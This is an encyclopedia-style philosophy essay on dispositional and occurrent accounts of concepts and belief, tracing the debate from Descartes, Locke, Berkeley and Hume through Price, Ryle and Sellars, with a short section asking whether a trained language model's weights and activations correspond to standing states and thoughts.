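# Dispositional and Occurrent Accounts of Concepts and Mental States, and What They Imply about Understanding in Animals and Machines

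## Having a concept and having it in mind

In the philosophy of mind, dispositional and occurrent accounts are two kinds of answer to the question of what it is to have a concept, hold a belief or understand a word. An occurrent account starts from something that happens in the mind at a particular time, such as an idea coming to mind or an act of assent. A dispositional account starts from what a person is able or inclined to do, say, think and feel in various circumstances. The dispute dates from the seventeenth century, when René Descartes and John Locke described thinking as a kind of inner viewing of ideas. It ran through Oxford philosophy of the 1940s and 1950s and continues in present arguments about whether animals and trained computer programs have concepts. Here, a concept is whatever a person has if they can think of things as being of a kind, such as dogs or triangles.

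In *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his 1960 Gifford Lectures, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price used the example of his own belief that Rome dates from 753 BC. He had believed this for many years, on the authority of his teachers, though he had not been thinking about it all that time. If believing it required thinking of it, he would have lost the belief whenever his attention moved elsewhere, and he would have lost most or all of his beliefs every night when he fell asleep. But a sleeper still believes that Rome dates from 753 BC, so something other than a current thought about Rome must make this true.

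The same question arises for concepts and for words. A vet who dozes off still has the concept of a dog. Gilbert Ryle used the example of a sleeper who knows French in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the best-known dispositional treatment of mental life. The question also arises within perception, even though perceiving happens at a particular time and mostly stops in sleep. Suppose someone looks at a white patch on a hillside and sees it as snow, and so as cold. The percept, meaning what is present to a person in seeing, hearing or touching, contains the white but not the cold. Broad (1954), in *Critical Notes*, a review of Price's *Thinking and Experience*, traced such cases to an associative disposition that past experiences of sight and touch together have set up. The perceiver feels no step from the white to the cold. Is the concept of snow then present to the mind as a further item, or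 is the perceiver simply ready for something cold?

### The basic terms

An occurrent state is a mental state that is going on at a given time, such as judging now that it is raining, though philosophers disagree about what it takes for a state to be going on. A disposition is a property that consists in, or shows itself in, what a thing would do in given circumstances, and a manifestation is an event in which the disposition shows itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the contrast with two sentences. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. Still, the first sentence would be false if there were no conditions in which the second would be true.

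A standing state is one that someone is in whether or not it is active, like the belief about Rome. Many writers use "standing" and "dispositional" interchangeably, but calling a belief "standing" leaves open whether it is a disposition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects the distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs with the idea that beliefs are mental representations. On this view, a belief is occurrent when its content is active, for instance in working memory, and standing when its content is in storage. The sleeper's belief is then a stored item, which may give rise to dispositions without being one itself.

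Standing beliefs also differ from tacit ones, which a person holds without having considered them. Few people have considered whether there are fewer than eleven planets, though most would agree at once if asked. Price's belief about the date of Rome was a standing one, because he had considered it and continued to hold it.

### What a disposition statement says

Price explained dispositions with a rubber band. It was about an inch long. Someone stretched it to about twice that length, and when he put it down it went back to roughly an inch. That was a single event. To call the band elastic is to claim a good deal more: that the same thing would have happened if someone had stretched it a minute earlier, that it would be happening now if someone were stretching and releasing it now, and that it will happen if someone does so at two o'clock tomorrow morning, when almost certainly nobody will.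 Conditionals of this kind, whose if-clauses describe something that does not happen, are counterfactual. In general form, a statement that a thing x has a certain disposition from time t1 to time t2 comes to this:

- for any time between t1 and t2, if x were then in circumstances c1, an event of kind A would follow;
- if x were then in circumstances c2, an event of kind B would follow; and so on.

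In the band example, c1 might be stretching the band, and A might be its return to its old length. Likewise, c2 might be bending the band, and B might be its return to its old shape.

A mental state's brevity is no evidence that it is an occurrence, because dispositions can also end, some of them within seconds. A rubber band loses its elasticity in strong heat or after some days of bright sunlight, and sealing wax is sticky only while it is in a candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. Some beliefs are just as brief. A motorist on a hot afternoon may believe for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then recognise a mirage.

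Price argued that, on a dispositional account, people cannot directly observe what they believe, a consequence he thought might be disturbing. Counterfactual conditionals are inductive hypotheses, and nobody can establish them just by looking at a rubber band or by introspecting. If "Price believes that Rome dates from 753 BC" is a statement of this kind, then Price's evidence for it is of the same general sort as other people's. This conflicts with the common conviction that people can usually tell what they believe without collecting evidence about themselves. Defenders of a dispositional account have to explain either how people can do this or why they mistakenly think they can.

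The conditionals also don't explain why they are true. Rubber consists of long, tangled molecules with links between them. Stretching straightens the molecules, and they coil up again when the rubber is released. A structure that explains why a thing has a disposition is called the disposition's categorical basis. Different structures can support the same disposition, much as a computer can store data using magnetic tape or lasers. Philosophers disagree about whether the basis ever matters to which mental state someone is in.

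### Capacities, tendencies and tracks

Ryle complained that philosophers who had noticed dispositions tended to lump together capacities, which are what someone can do, and tendencies, which are what someone is apt to do. Any dog that tends to howl at the moon is able to, but a dog may be able to howl and never do it. On Ryle's account, "know" is a capacity verb, because whoever knows something is equipped to get it right. "Believe" is a tendency verb, closer to words for habits and loyalties, and someone can believe something and be wrong. This difference explains why people ask how someone knows a thing but why someone believes it.

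"Can" has several senses. A puppy can swim without lessons. A man who has learned to swim and not forgotten how can swim, while a man who has never learned can swim only in the sense that he would learn if someone taught him. The sleeper who knows French is like the man who has learned, and so is anyone who has the concept of a dog. An infant who will acquire that concept one day is like the man who has yet to be taught.

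Having a concept seems to be mostly a capacity and holding a belief mostly a tendency, so a failure to act accordingly is weaker evidence against having the concept than against holding the belief. If a man who doesn't want to fall in walks to the middle of a frozen pond, that is strong evidence that he doesn't believe the ice is thin. But an animal may be able to separate triangles from circles even if it never does, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence that it can't.

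Dispositions also differ in how many ways they show themselves. Brittleness is roughly single-track, since brittle things break when something strikes them. Ryle put a man's smoking habit in the same class, but pointed out that pride has no such standard manifestation. To convey the particular pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what the woman did, said, thought and felt in many situations. Such dispositions are multi-track or, as Price called them in *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, the next of the Gifford Lectures, "multiform". Price's chief example was belief. A passenger with the map shows that he thinks the car is on the right road by leaving the map folded for twenty minutes. Someone who believes that a colleague has gone away for the weekend shows it by a flicker of surprise at a light in the colleague's window.

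Because a belief can show itself in an open-ended number of ways, it is hard to define the belief or to prove that someone lacks it. Ryle accepted this vagueness. In his example, we still say a man knows French even if he fails to respond to it when drunk or panicking, or can't follow a highly technical treatise. He only needs to cope with most ordinary French most of the time.

### Three questions about concepts

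Broad's account of the theories that Price discussed distinguishes three things that philosophers often confuse: what a concept is, what it is to have one, and what happens when someone uses one. One of these theories identifies concepts with universals, the properties that many particular things share, such as being a dog. On this theory, having the concept of a dog means having acquired a capacity to apprehend that universal when no dog is present, and using the concept means actually apprehending it. So even a theory that treats thinking as a kind of inspection treats having a concept as a disposition.

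Price's own answers are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price*, he took a concept to be the disposition to recognise its instances. What a concept is and what it is to have one then become nearly the same question, and a concept can be used in different ways, such as recognising a dog in the street, drawing one, calling up an image of one, or following a conversation about one.

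Broad reported two tests for having a general concept. A person must be able to recognise instances that are present to the senses and to think of instances when none is present. Someone who passes both tests for dogs has the concept of a dog, but passing does not establish whether they had an image, a word or nothing in particular in mind at the time.

### Which use of "believes" is basic

Almost everyone accepts that the sleeper has his belief, and so that "believes" has a dispositional use. The dispute is over whether that use is the basic one. Price set out the two sides in the *Introduction* to the Gifford Lectures. According to what he called the Occurrence Analysis, which he found in Locke, David Hume and John Henry Newman, the word's basic use is for something that happens. Saying that the sleeper believes in the traditional date of Rome means that if he considered it, a believing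 would take place in him. For Locke and Newman this would be an act of assent, and for Hume a special force or vividness in the idea. According to the Dispositional Analysis, believings never happen. A man looking anxiously at the clouds at 4.35 in the afternoon may well be manifesting his belief that it will rain, but on this view it makes no sense to say that he is engaged in believing it at that moment.

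Some psychological verbs, such as "fear", have both a dispositional and an occurrent use. A person may fear adders for years without meeting one, and may also feel fear at a particular moment because an adder is on the path. Ryle thought that theorists had wrongly assumed the same of "know" and "believe". A baker can be baking now, but a solicitor is never "solicitoring", only drafting a will or defending a client. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the solicitor does the real solicitoring in secret.

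Ryle's most persuasive example against the Occurrence Analysis is a skater who keeps declaring, even to himself, that the ice will hold, but stays at the edge of the pond and calls his children back from the middle. His repeated assent is not enough for belief, though a defender of the older view can reply that he never really assented. Conduct does not settle the matter alone either. In Price's example, a man who knows that coal gas explodes smells it in the cellar, panics and strikes a match, yet it is natural to say that he believed all along that the gas explodes and that panic stopped the belief from showing. Price ended by counting inner acts of assent among the many manifestations of a belief, which keeps the experience that the Occurrence Analysis relied on but no longer gives it a special status.

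### Trained networks

The classic literature on belief treated thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a very generous dispositional view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that large language models, programs that produce text, challenge that assumption. These programs are artificial neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit has the weights 2 and −3. Given the inputs 1 and 0.5, it computes 2 − 1.5 and passes on 0.5. Given 1 and 1, it computes 2 − 3 and passes on 0. The numbers that units compute are called activations. Training sets the weights by running the network on an example, measuring how far the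 output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a vast number of examples. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text in numerical form, and the output gives a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes new activations each time. A network that is stored on a disk but not running therefore has all its weights but no activations.

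A network's weights don't correspond straightforwardly to a sleeper's standing states, nor do its activations to what goes on in a waking mind. The weights are a structure, which makes them a candidate for the categorical basis of what the network is disposed to do, and it takes further argument to show that any activation amounts to a thought.

### Four positions

The main accounts of concepts and understanding are these:

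- On the inspection view, which Price called the classical theory, to think with a concept is to have an inner or abstract object before the mind, such as the ideas of Descartes and Locke.
- On Ryle's dispositional view, to understand a word or hold a belief is to be able or apt to do, say, think and feel an open-ended range of things, with no need for a special inner act behind them.
- On Price's version of the dispositional view, a concept is at bottom a recognitional capacity, the capacity to take an instance of a kind as such when one meets it, though it shows itself in many other ways as well.
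- On the representational view, which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor did most to develop, to have a concept or a belief is to have a stored inner item with a content and a causal role, whether or not introspection can find it.

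## Ideas as things the mind inspects: Descartes, Locke and sense-data

On the inspection view, thinking resembles looking. In the second of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes described holding a piece of fresh beeswax near a fire. The wax lost its taste of honey, its scent, colour, shape and hardness, yet the same wax remained. So his understanding of what the wax was could not consist in any of those sensations. It could not be a mental picture either, because he understood that wax can take on more shapes than he could picture. He concluded that he grasped the nature of the wax by what he called an inspection of the mind alone.

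Descartes used the word "idea" for whatever the mind perceives immediately. Thomas Hobbes objected that an idea is an image, and that nobody has an image of God. Descartes replied that his use of the word also covered things nobody can picture. In the Sixth Meditation he compared a triangle, which he could picture easily, with a figure that has a thousand sides. His mental picture of the thousand-sided figure was too confused to distinguish it from one with ten thousand sides, but he understood that the two figures differ. So the fact that people often think without images doesn't count against his account.

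Descartes's best evidence that there is something to inspect came from geometry. In the Fifth Meditation he pointed out that a triangle's longest side lies opposite its largest angle. He had to accept this once he saw it clearly, and it would be true even if no triangle existed outside his thought. Nobody can decide this about triangles the way a novelist decides what a character does next. A natural explanation is that the geometer examines an object and finds out what it is like. A defender of dispositions can answer that abilities also have consequences nobody foresaw. The rules of chess entail that a king and two knights cannot force mate against a lone king, and people who already knew how to play had to discover this. Still, the inspection view readily explains what the geometer is thinking about, while the dispositional view has to construct an explanation.

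Descartes was less clear about what kind of thing an idea is. He warned in the preface to the *Meditations* that the word can mean either an act of the intellect or the thing the act represents. If an idea is only an act, having an idea of the sun is just thinking of the sun, and there is no further object to inspect. Two of his successors, Nicolas Malebranche and Antoine Arnauld, argued about this for years. Malebranche took ideas to be objects distinct from anyone's thinking, while Arnauld identified them with acts of thinking.

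Locke gave the view its widest scope in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He used "idea" for "whatsoever is the object of the understanding when a man thinks", which included the whiteness of a snowball, gratitude, an army and the universe. He offered no proof that ideas exist, since he thought everyone is conscious of their own and can tell from other people's words and actions that others have them too.

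Locke did, however, use ideas to explain how speech differs from a parrot's noises. Words, on his account, are signs of ideas in the speaker's mind. People sometimes learn a word before they have the idea, and until they get it they too speak like parrots. Locke also argued that words cannot always supply an idea. A blind man might be told that light consists of little globes striking the back of the eye. Even if this were true and he understood every word, he would have no more idea of light than if he had been told about fairies hitting tennis balls at people's foreheads. The example is effective against the view that saying the right things about light is enough for having the concept, but less so against a dispositional view that includes the ability to recognize light, because the blind man also can't tell by looking whether a lamp is on.

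### Locke's general ideas

Everything that exists is particular, Locke thought, but most words are general. No one could remember a separate name for every sheep and every grain of sand. Even if someone could, the names would be useless in conversation with people who had never met those sheep. Words become general by standing for general ideas, and Locke described how a child comes to have one:

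1. The child has ideas of particular people, such as its nurse and its mother. These are like pictures of them, and the names "nurse" and "mamma" apply to those individuals only.
2. The child meets more people and notices that they resemble its father and mother in shape and in other ways.
3. It leaves out of its ideas of Peter and James whatever is peculiar to each and keeps what they have in common. It adds nothing new.
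4. It gives the name "man" to what remains.
5. The remaining idea then serves as a standard, so that whatever agrees with it counts as a man.

A thinker can continue the procedure by taking the ideas of a man and a horse and dropping everything except a body with life, sense and the power to move itself, which leaves the idea of an animal. Dropping sense and movement as well leaves the idea of a living thing. An abstract idea of this kind is the meaning of a general word and the rule by which people sort things under that word. It can exist even when nothing matches it, so people can think about mermaids because they have the idea of one.

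Locke concluded that animals do not abstract, since they use no words or other general signs. He also admitted that abstraction is hard even for people, and argued that children know particular truths long before general maxims. His example of a difficult abstraction was the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He called it something imperfect that cannot exist, an idea that combines parts of several inconsistent ideas.

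The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), quoted this passage and asked readers to look in their own minds for an idea that fitted its description. He was sure he had none. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a hand apart from its body, but any hand he imagined had some particular shape and colour. He could separate in thought only things that could exist separately, and no triangle could exist without sides of some definite proportions. He also found it hard to believe that two children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". Locke's argument about animals assumed that whoever uses general words must have abstract ideas, which Berkeley denied.

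Locke has a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency. On his account, the child leaves things out and never has to combine "equilateral" with "scalene". Elsewhere in the *Essay* he gave the essence of a triangle as a figure that encloses a space between three lines, which involves no contradiction. Images can leave things out as well. A drawing of a stick man doesn't show what colour his hair is. But its lines have a definite thickness and length, and viewers can't tell from the lines alone that they should ignore how thin the man is. They ignore it because they know how to interpret such drawings. If general ideas work like this, their generality depends partly on how the thinker uses them.

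Berkeley reached this conclusion by considering a geometer's diagram. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a particular line, black and an inch long, but the demonstration holds for every line because the geometer makes this one stand for all the others. Berkeley considered the obvious objection that proving the angles of a right-angled isosceles triangle add up to two right angles doesn't show that the same is true of other triangles.

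A standard proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles illustrates Berkeley's answer. A straight line is drawn through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angle between this line and the left side equals the left-hand base angle, and the angle between the line and the right side equals the right-hand base angle. These two angles and the one at the top make up a straight line, so they add up to two right angles. The triangle in the diagram has a right angle and two equal sides, but no step of the proof mentions them. Berkeley concluded that the proof holds for all triangles because it leaves these features out, not because it concerns an abstract triangle.

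In a later edition, Berkeley added that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. This concedes more than it seems to, because two people may have exactly the same triangle in mind, one considering it as a triangle and the other as a right-angled triangle, and a list of what is before their minds would not show the difference. He also thought that people often use words successfully with no idea in mind, as they use letters in algebra, where each letter stands for a quantity but nobody has to think of it at every step.

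### Hume: present "only in power"

Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), called Berkeley's theory one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and tried to explain how one idea can stand for many. The idea of a man applies to men of every size, so it seems that it must represent either all sizes at once, which would take an infinite mind, or no size in particular. Most philosophers had accepted the second option, but Hume thought it impossible for three reasons. First, the length of a line is not distinct from the line, so thought cannot separate them. Second, ideas are copies of impressions, by which he meant sensations and feelings, and every impression has a definite degree of each of its qualities. Third, a triangle without definite proportions could not exist, so nobody can form a clear idea of one.

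He therefore tried to show how a finite mind can represent all the sizes. People acquire a habit by applying one name to many things that resemble each other. Hearing the name later brings one individual to mind in full detail and revives the habit. The other individuals are "not really and in fact present to the mind, but only in power". The thinker is ready to call up whichever of them is needed.

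Hume illustrated this with a false statement about triangles. Someone hears the word "triangle", thinks of an equilateral one, and then hears that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. This is true of the triangle they have in mind, so a person with only that triangle to go on would agree. But scalene and isosceles triangles then come to mind, and the person sees that the statement is false. Here the person's understanding of the word "triangle" shows in what they would think of next.

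The same image can also go with different words. Hume thought that people can use the image of an equilateral triangle an inch high to reason with the terms "figure", "rectilinear figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle" without confusing them. If he was right, inspecting the image would not reveal which of the five concepts a person was using. That depends on which further cases the person is ready to produce. This is a more serious difficulty for the inspection view than the oddity of Locke's triangle, because it remains even when the object before the mind is perfectly clear.

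Hume still relied on inner objects, since he held that people form the idea of some individual whenever they use a general term. But he allowed that the ideas are often incomplete. For example, hardly anyone has an adequate idea of a thousand, only a power to produce one using the decimal system. Similarly, people who talk of war and negotiation seldom bring to mind the simpler ideas that make up these complex ones, yet they immediately notice the absurdity of saying that the weaker side always resorts to conquest.

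Hume could not explain why the right ideas arrive when a thinker needs them, and he attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Resemblance partly explains it, since the habit gathers things that are alike. But an equilateral triangle resembles a square in being regular and a scalene triangle in having three sides, so the word "triangle" has to revive a habit that follows the second resemblance and ignores the first. A follower of Locke could say that this is possible only because the thinker has grasped what all triangles have in common. The follower would then have to explain this grasp, and calling it the inspection of an abstract idea brings back the problem of what such an idea is like.

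### Ideas that nobody is having

Descartes and Locke themselves appealed to powers to explain how people can have ideas that are not before their minds. In *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), Descartes answered Henricus Regius, a professor of medicine at Utrecht, who had argued that the mind needs no innate ideas because its power of thinking is enough. Descartes replied that he had never meant innate ideas to be anything more than this power. He had called some ideas innate because they came from his power of thinking alone, not from external objects or his own choice. In the same sense, he wrote, gout and kidney stones are innate in certain families. Babies in these families are born with a tendency to contract the diseases, though they do not suffer from them in the womb.

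On this comparison, a newborn with an innate idea of God has only a tendency to develop the ability to think of God at will, as an adult can. It has no object before its mind. Descartes thus used "idea" both for something the mind immediately perceives and for a disposition to come to perceive it.

Locke tried to rule this out. He pointed out that small children have never thought of the principle that a thing cannot both be and not be. He thought it was close to a contradiction to say that the principle is nevertheless imprinted on their minds, because imprinting something on a mind can only mean making the mind perceive it. Saying that children have the capacity to know the principle would not help, because they have the capacity to know every truth they will ever learn. All of those truths would then be innate, and calling a principle innate would not distinguish it from the others.

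Yet Locke also held that ideas are nothing but actual perceptions, which cease to exist when nobody perceives them. He called memory a storehouse, but then took the comparison back, writing that stored ideas are "actually nowhere". They are in the memory only in the sense that the mind has a power to revive perceptions it once had, together with the awareness of having had them before.

On Locke's account, then, having an idea while not thinking of it is a disposition. A sleeping vet has the idea of a dog only in the sense that she can revive it. This doesn't flatly contradict his argument against innate principles, where he denied that a truth could be in the mind if the mind had *never yet* perceived it, because a remembered idea has already been perceived.

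Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to both halves of this position in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a chapter-by-chapter reply to Locke written in the early 1700s but not published until 1765. He argued that everyone knows countless things they are not thinking about, and often can't recall them even when they need to. If acquired knowledge can be in the mind unnoticed, there is no reason why innate knowledge could not be too.

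Locke complained that all truths would then be innate, and Leibniz replied by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A capacity to learn anything is like a uniform block, which can take the shape of Hercules or any other shape. Innate ideas are like veins that already mark out the figure of Hercules in a block. Hercules is then in a way innate in the marble, though a sculptor still has to work to uncover him.

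Leibniz also objected to Locke's power to revive perceptions. He was surprised that Locke was content with bare powers, which Locke would not have accepted from the medieval Aristotelians. He argued that something of a past thought must remain, in both the soul and the body, that disposes people to have the thought again, since otherwise nobody could explain how they remember it. Locke had raised the possibility that some brains hold impressions like marble and others like sand, but had declined to pursue it.

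One of Locke's own examples shows why Leibniz was right to press the point. A bird practising a tune it heard yesterday gets closer with each attempt. Locke argued that the bird must have an idea of the tune to use as a pattern, since the tune is no longer being played. But if the idea did not exist overnight, something else must explain why the bird revives that tune in the morning and not another. In modern terms, Leibniz was asking for the categorical basis of the disposition. He did not think this basis had to be open to inspection, since he believed that the mind is full of perceptions too slight to notice, as when someone by the sea hears the roar without picking out the sound of each wave.

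### Belief as a lively idea

If thinking of a dog outside the door is having a certain idea, we still need to explain what more is involved in believing that a dog is there. Hume claimed to be the first philosopher to notice this problem. In *Hume's Analysis of Belief*, another of the Gifford Lectures, Price examined Hume's solution as the most famous version of the theory that believing is an occurrence.

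Hume argued that believing something differs from merely conceiving it in the manner of conceiving, not in any extra idea. If someone told him that Caesar died in his bed, he would form the same ideas as the speaker without believing them. If belief were a further idea, people could believe whatever they pleased, because they can combine ideas at will. The only plausible candidate would be the idea of existence, which adds nothing, since thinking of God and thinking of God as existing are the same. Hume compared the difference between conceiving and believing to a shade of colour becoming brighter without becoming another shade. He defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

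The idea gets its liveliness from the impression. When someone who has always found flames hot sees a flame across the room, the sight brings heat to mind and passes some of its force to that idea, so that it is almost as if the person felt the heat. In another of Hume's examples, a person looking out of a basement window sees a pair of legs go by and believes that a whole human being is passing. The belief is so close to sensation that most people would say they had seen a man.

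Price stressed that Hume did not mean "vivid" by "lively". People can have vivid daydreams without believing them, and can believe things without having any image. Hume also tried "force", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", and finally admitted that the feeling has no proper name except "belief". His account therefore avoids the crude objection that vividness and belief can occur separately, but it leaves readers to identify the feeling for themselves.

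Even with that allowance, the definition covers too little. Most people believe that water expands when it freezes, and they can believe it while looking at a desk and hearing traffic. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher writing in the 1920s, suggested that there are no general beliefs, only habits of forming particular ones, such as believing of each flame that it is hot. Price objected that general beliefs can contradict each other, as the belief that whales are mammals contradicts the belief that they are fish, but habits cannot. The objection may prove too much, because it would count against treating any belief as a disposition. Price himself concluded that philosophers should analyze particular and general beliefs in the same way, either both as occurrent or both as dispositional.

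A more basic question is whether the feeling matters at all. Hume imagined two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. He thought the reader of history would have a livelier conception of the events and care more about the people in them. But suppose the reader of history is a bored student and the reader of the romance is in tears. The student still believes what the book says, since she would rely on it in an exam and revise her other opinions to fit it. She counts as believing it because of this influence on her reasoning and conduct.

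Hume recognised that influence, writing that belief makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions". Price noticed in the Gifford Lectures that most of Hume's words for the feeling literally describe causal powers. "Firm", for example, describes something that resists pressure. Hume probably regarded the influence as an effect of the feeling, but the example of the bored student suggests that the influence can be present without the feeling.

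### Sense-data

The inspection view looks most plausible for percepts, because in seeing there does appear to be something there to see. Price made the case in his first book, *Perception* (1932), with the example of a tomato. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who seems to see a tomato can doubt whether it is one. It might be a piece of painted wax, a reflection or a hallucination.
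2. They cannot doubt "that something is red and round then and there".
3. In a hallucination, no material thing in front of them is red and round, so the red, round thing must be something else. Price called it a sense-datum.
4. Hallucinations and illusions can be just like normal seeing as far as the experience goes. It is therefore reasonable to think that a person who sees a real tomato is also aware of a sense-datum, which is distinct from the tomato's surface.

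Price claimed less for sense-data than his critics often supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not say whether they are mental, physical or neither. He also accepted that people get details of them wrong, such as whether a patch is the same shade of red all over, though he thought that nobody could mistake a colour for a sound.

A critic can object that the person may be certain only that something *looks* red, not that a red thing exists. A white wall looks pink under a red lamp, but it does not follow that anything pink is present. Price replied that "it looks pink" must mean either that the wall presents a pink sense-datum, in which case sense-data exist, or that the speaker is inclined to think the wall is pink. The second reading leaves out the experience, because the wall still looks pink to a person who knows about the lamp and has no inclination to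 think the wall is pink.

This is a good argument against reducing looks to inclinations, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Price gave no good reason to think that these are the only two options. Looking pink could simply be a relation between the wall, the light and the perceiver, with no further object involved. This works well for the wall but less well for hallucinations, where there may be no object that looks pink. Someone who rejects sense-data could reply that it merely seems to the person hallucinating that a pink thing is there, just as someone can search for a city of gold when there is none. Ryle also rejected sense-data, as part of a dispositional account of perceiving.

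The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed a further difficulty in *The Problem of the Speckled Hen* (1942). Someone glances at a hen with many speckles. If their sense-datum has exactly 48 speckles, it has a property they cannot read off it, at least at a glance. If it has many speckles but no particular number, it is as strange as Locke's triangle. Price's allowance for mistakes of detail supports saying that it has 48, but then an object can be fully present to someone who does not know what it is like.

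### Sensing and knowing

Wilfrid Sellars, who had been a pupil of Price, turned this gap between presence and knowledge into a general objection. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he set out three claims that defenders of sense-data tended to accept:

- Whoever senses a red sense-datum thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn how to know facts such as that something is red, because knowing them involves classifying things.

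These cannot all be true. If sensing needed no learning and brought such knowledge with it, people could know that things are red without having learned to. Sellars thought the mistake was to confuse having a sensation, which a baby can do, with knowing that something is the case. A red patch is a particular thing, while *that it is red* is a fact about it, and sensing the patch is not enough to know the fact.

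Sellars also questioned whether "looks" is a safer starting point. In his story, a young tie seller has always worked by daylight. When electric light comes to the shop, he calls a blue tie green, and his friends correct him. He learns to say that the tie *looks* green indoors. Sellars argued that he can do this only because he can already tell green things from blue ones in normal light and has some idea of what normal light is. If so, even the cautious report "it looks red" depends on a good deal of learning.

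A defender of Price can reply that he never claimed that sensing is knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent argument by Timm Triplett along these lines. For Price, sensing was direct acquaintance with a particular, so a person could sense a red patch without knowing that it was red. This reply escapes the inconsistency, and sense-data may still exist even if Sellars's objection is right. But the reply weakens the tomato argument, which started from Price's certainty that something was red and round. That something is red and round is already a fact, and to be certain of it Price needed to have the concepts of red and round and apply them correctly, so the sense-datum alone could not have made him certain.

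In *Perception*, Price held that seeing a tree involves accepting, without inference, that there is a material thing there, and that this acceptance uses concepts. He thought the most basic of these concepts are innate. So Sellars's objection forces the inspection view to make room for abilities, but those abilities need not be acquired. Someone who believes in innate concepts can reject the claim that people must learn to classify. Locke couldn't give this reply, because he held that all ideas come from experience. He could say that people are born able to tell one sensation from another, but then he would have to explain how this ability leads to knowledge that something is red.

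The objection applies to abstract ideas as well as to sense-data. In Locke's account, the child uses its idea of a man as a standard and counts whatever agrees with it as a man. To do so, the child has to recognise that a particular person agrees with the standard. If this required a second standard, using the second would require a third, and so on, so at some point the child must be able to tell without a further standard. A Platonist may insist that having a universal before the mind is enough to understand it, but that understanding would be of little use to someone who could not recognise a man on meeting one.

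By the time he wrote *Thinking and Experience* (1953), Price had given up the view that concepts are things the mind inspects. He then revised his account of acquaintance in the published version of his Gifford Lectures (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that to be acquainted with something, such as a place, a person or a poem, one must have encountered it at first hand and grown familiar with it. Sense-data are too brief for anyone to grow familiar with, so Price denied that people are acquainted with them.

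## Understanding as a disposition: Ryle and Wittgenstein

Ryle traced the inspection view to a wider picture of mental life, which he called the official doctrine in the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind* and attributed chiefly to Descartes. According to this doctrine, each person has two histories, one of the body and one of the mind. Anyone can observe what happens to a person's body, but only that person can observe what happens in their mind, by a kind of inward look that cannot go wrong. Other people have to infer it from how the body moves. On this view, words like "know", "hope" and "witty" stand for events in the mental history, or for tendencies to undergo such events.

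Ryle objected that people would then have no way to check whether they were applying these words to each other correctly. Someone who sees a railway signal move can infer that a lever has moved in the signal-box, because people have visited signal-boxes and know how levers work signals, but nobody can visit another person's mind. Generalising from one's own mind would be like drawing conclusions about every signal-box after visiting one. Yet teachers, biographers and friends mostly apply the words well and correct their mistakes. A supporter of the official doctrine can reply that scientists often have good reason to believe in things nobody has observed, because those things best explain what people do observe, and that hidden mental events might be similar. Ryle's objection is therefore strongest against those who think our only evidence about other minds is an analogy with our own.

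Ryle also thought that the doctrine rested on a category mistake, which means treating something as if it belonged to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects one more institution, but the University is the way in which those institutions work together. Ryle thought that people make the same mistake about a clown who trips on purpose, after much rehearsal and at the perfect moment, when they look for his wit in a hidden mental performance rather than in the tripping they have just watched.

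The comparison explains the charge but doesn't prove it. The visitor is clearly wrong because everyone else knows what a university is, whereas Ryle and Descartes disagree about what a mind is. So Ryle needed a separate argument that wit, skill and understanding are not further events, which he gave in his second chapter.

### The regress argument

The argument is directed at what Ryle called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, to do something intelligently is to do two things: to consider a suitable rule, and then to act on it. A cook has to recite the recipe to himself before he can follow it. Set out in steps, Ryle's argument in *The Concept of Mind* is this:

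1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule, and this guides what they do.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. It can make an action intelligent only if the person does it intelligently.
4. By step 1, the person must then have considered another rule first, about which rule to consider. By steps 2 and 3 they must have done that intelligently too, and so on without end.
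5. Nobody can get through an endless series of acts before doing anything.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle pointed to two places where the regress starts. The first is choosing a rule. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning could foolishly call to mind a recipe instead of a moral principle. The second is applying the rule, since rules are general and situations are particular. A soldier may accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a poor general because he cannot tell when a principle applies. A further principle about when to apply principles would raise the same problem.

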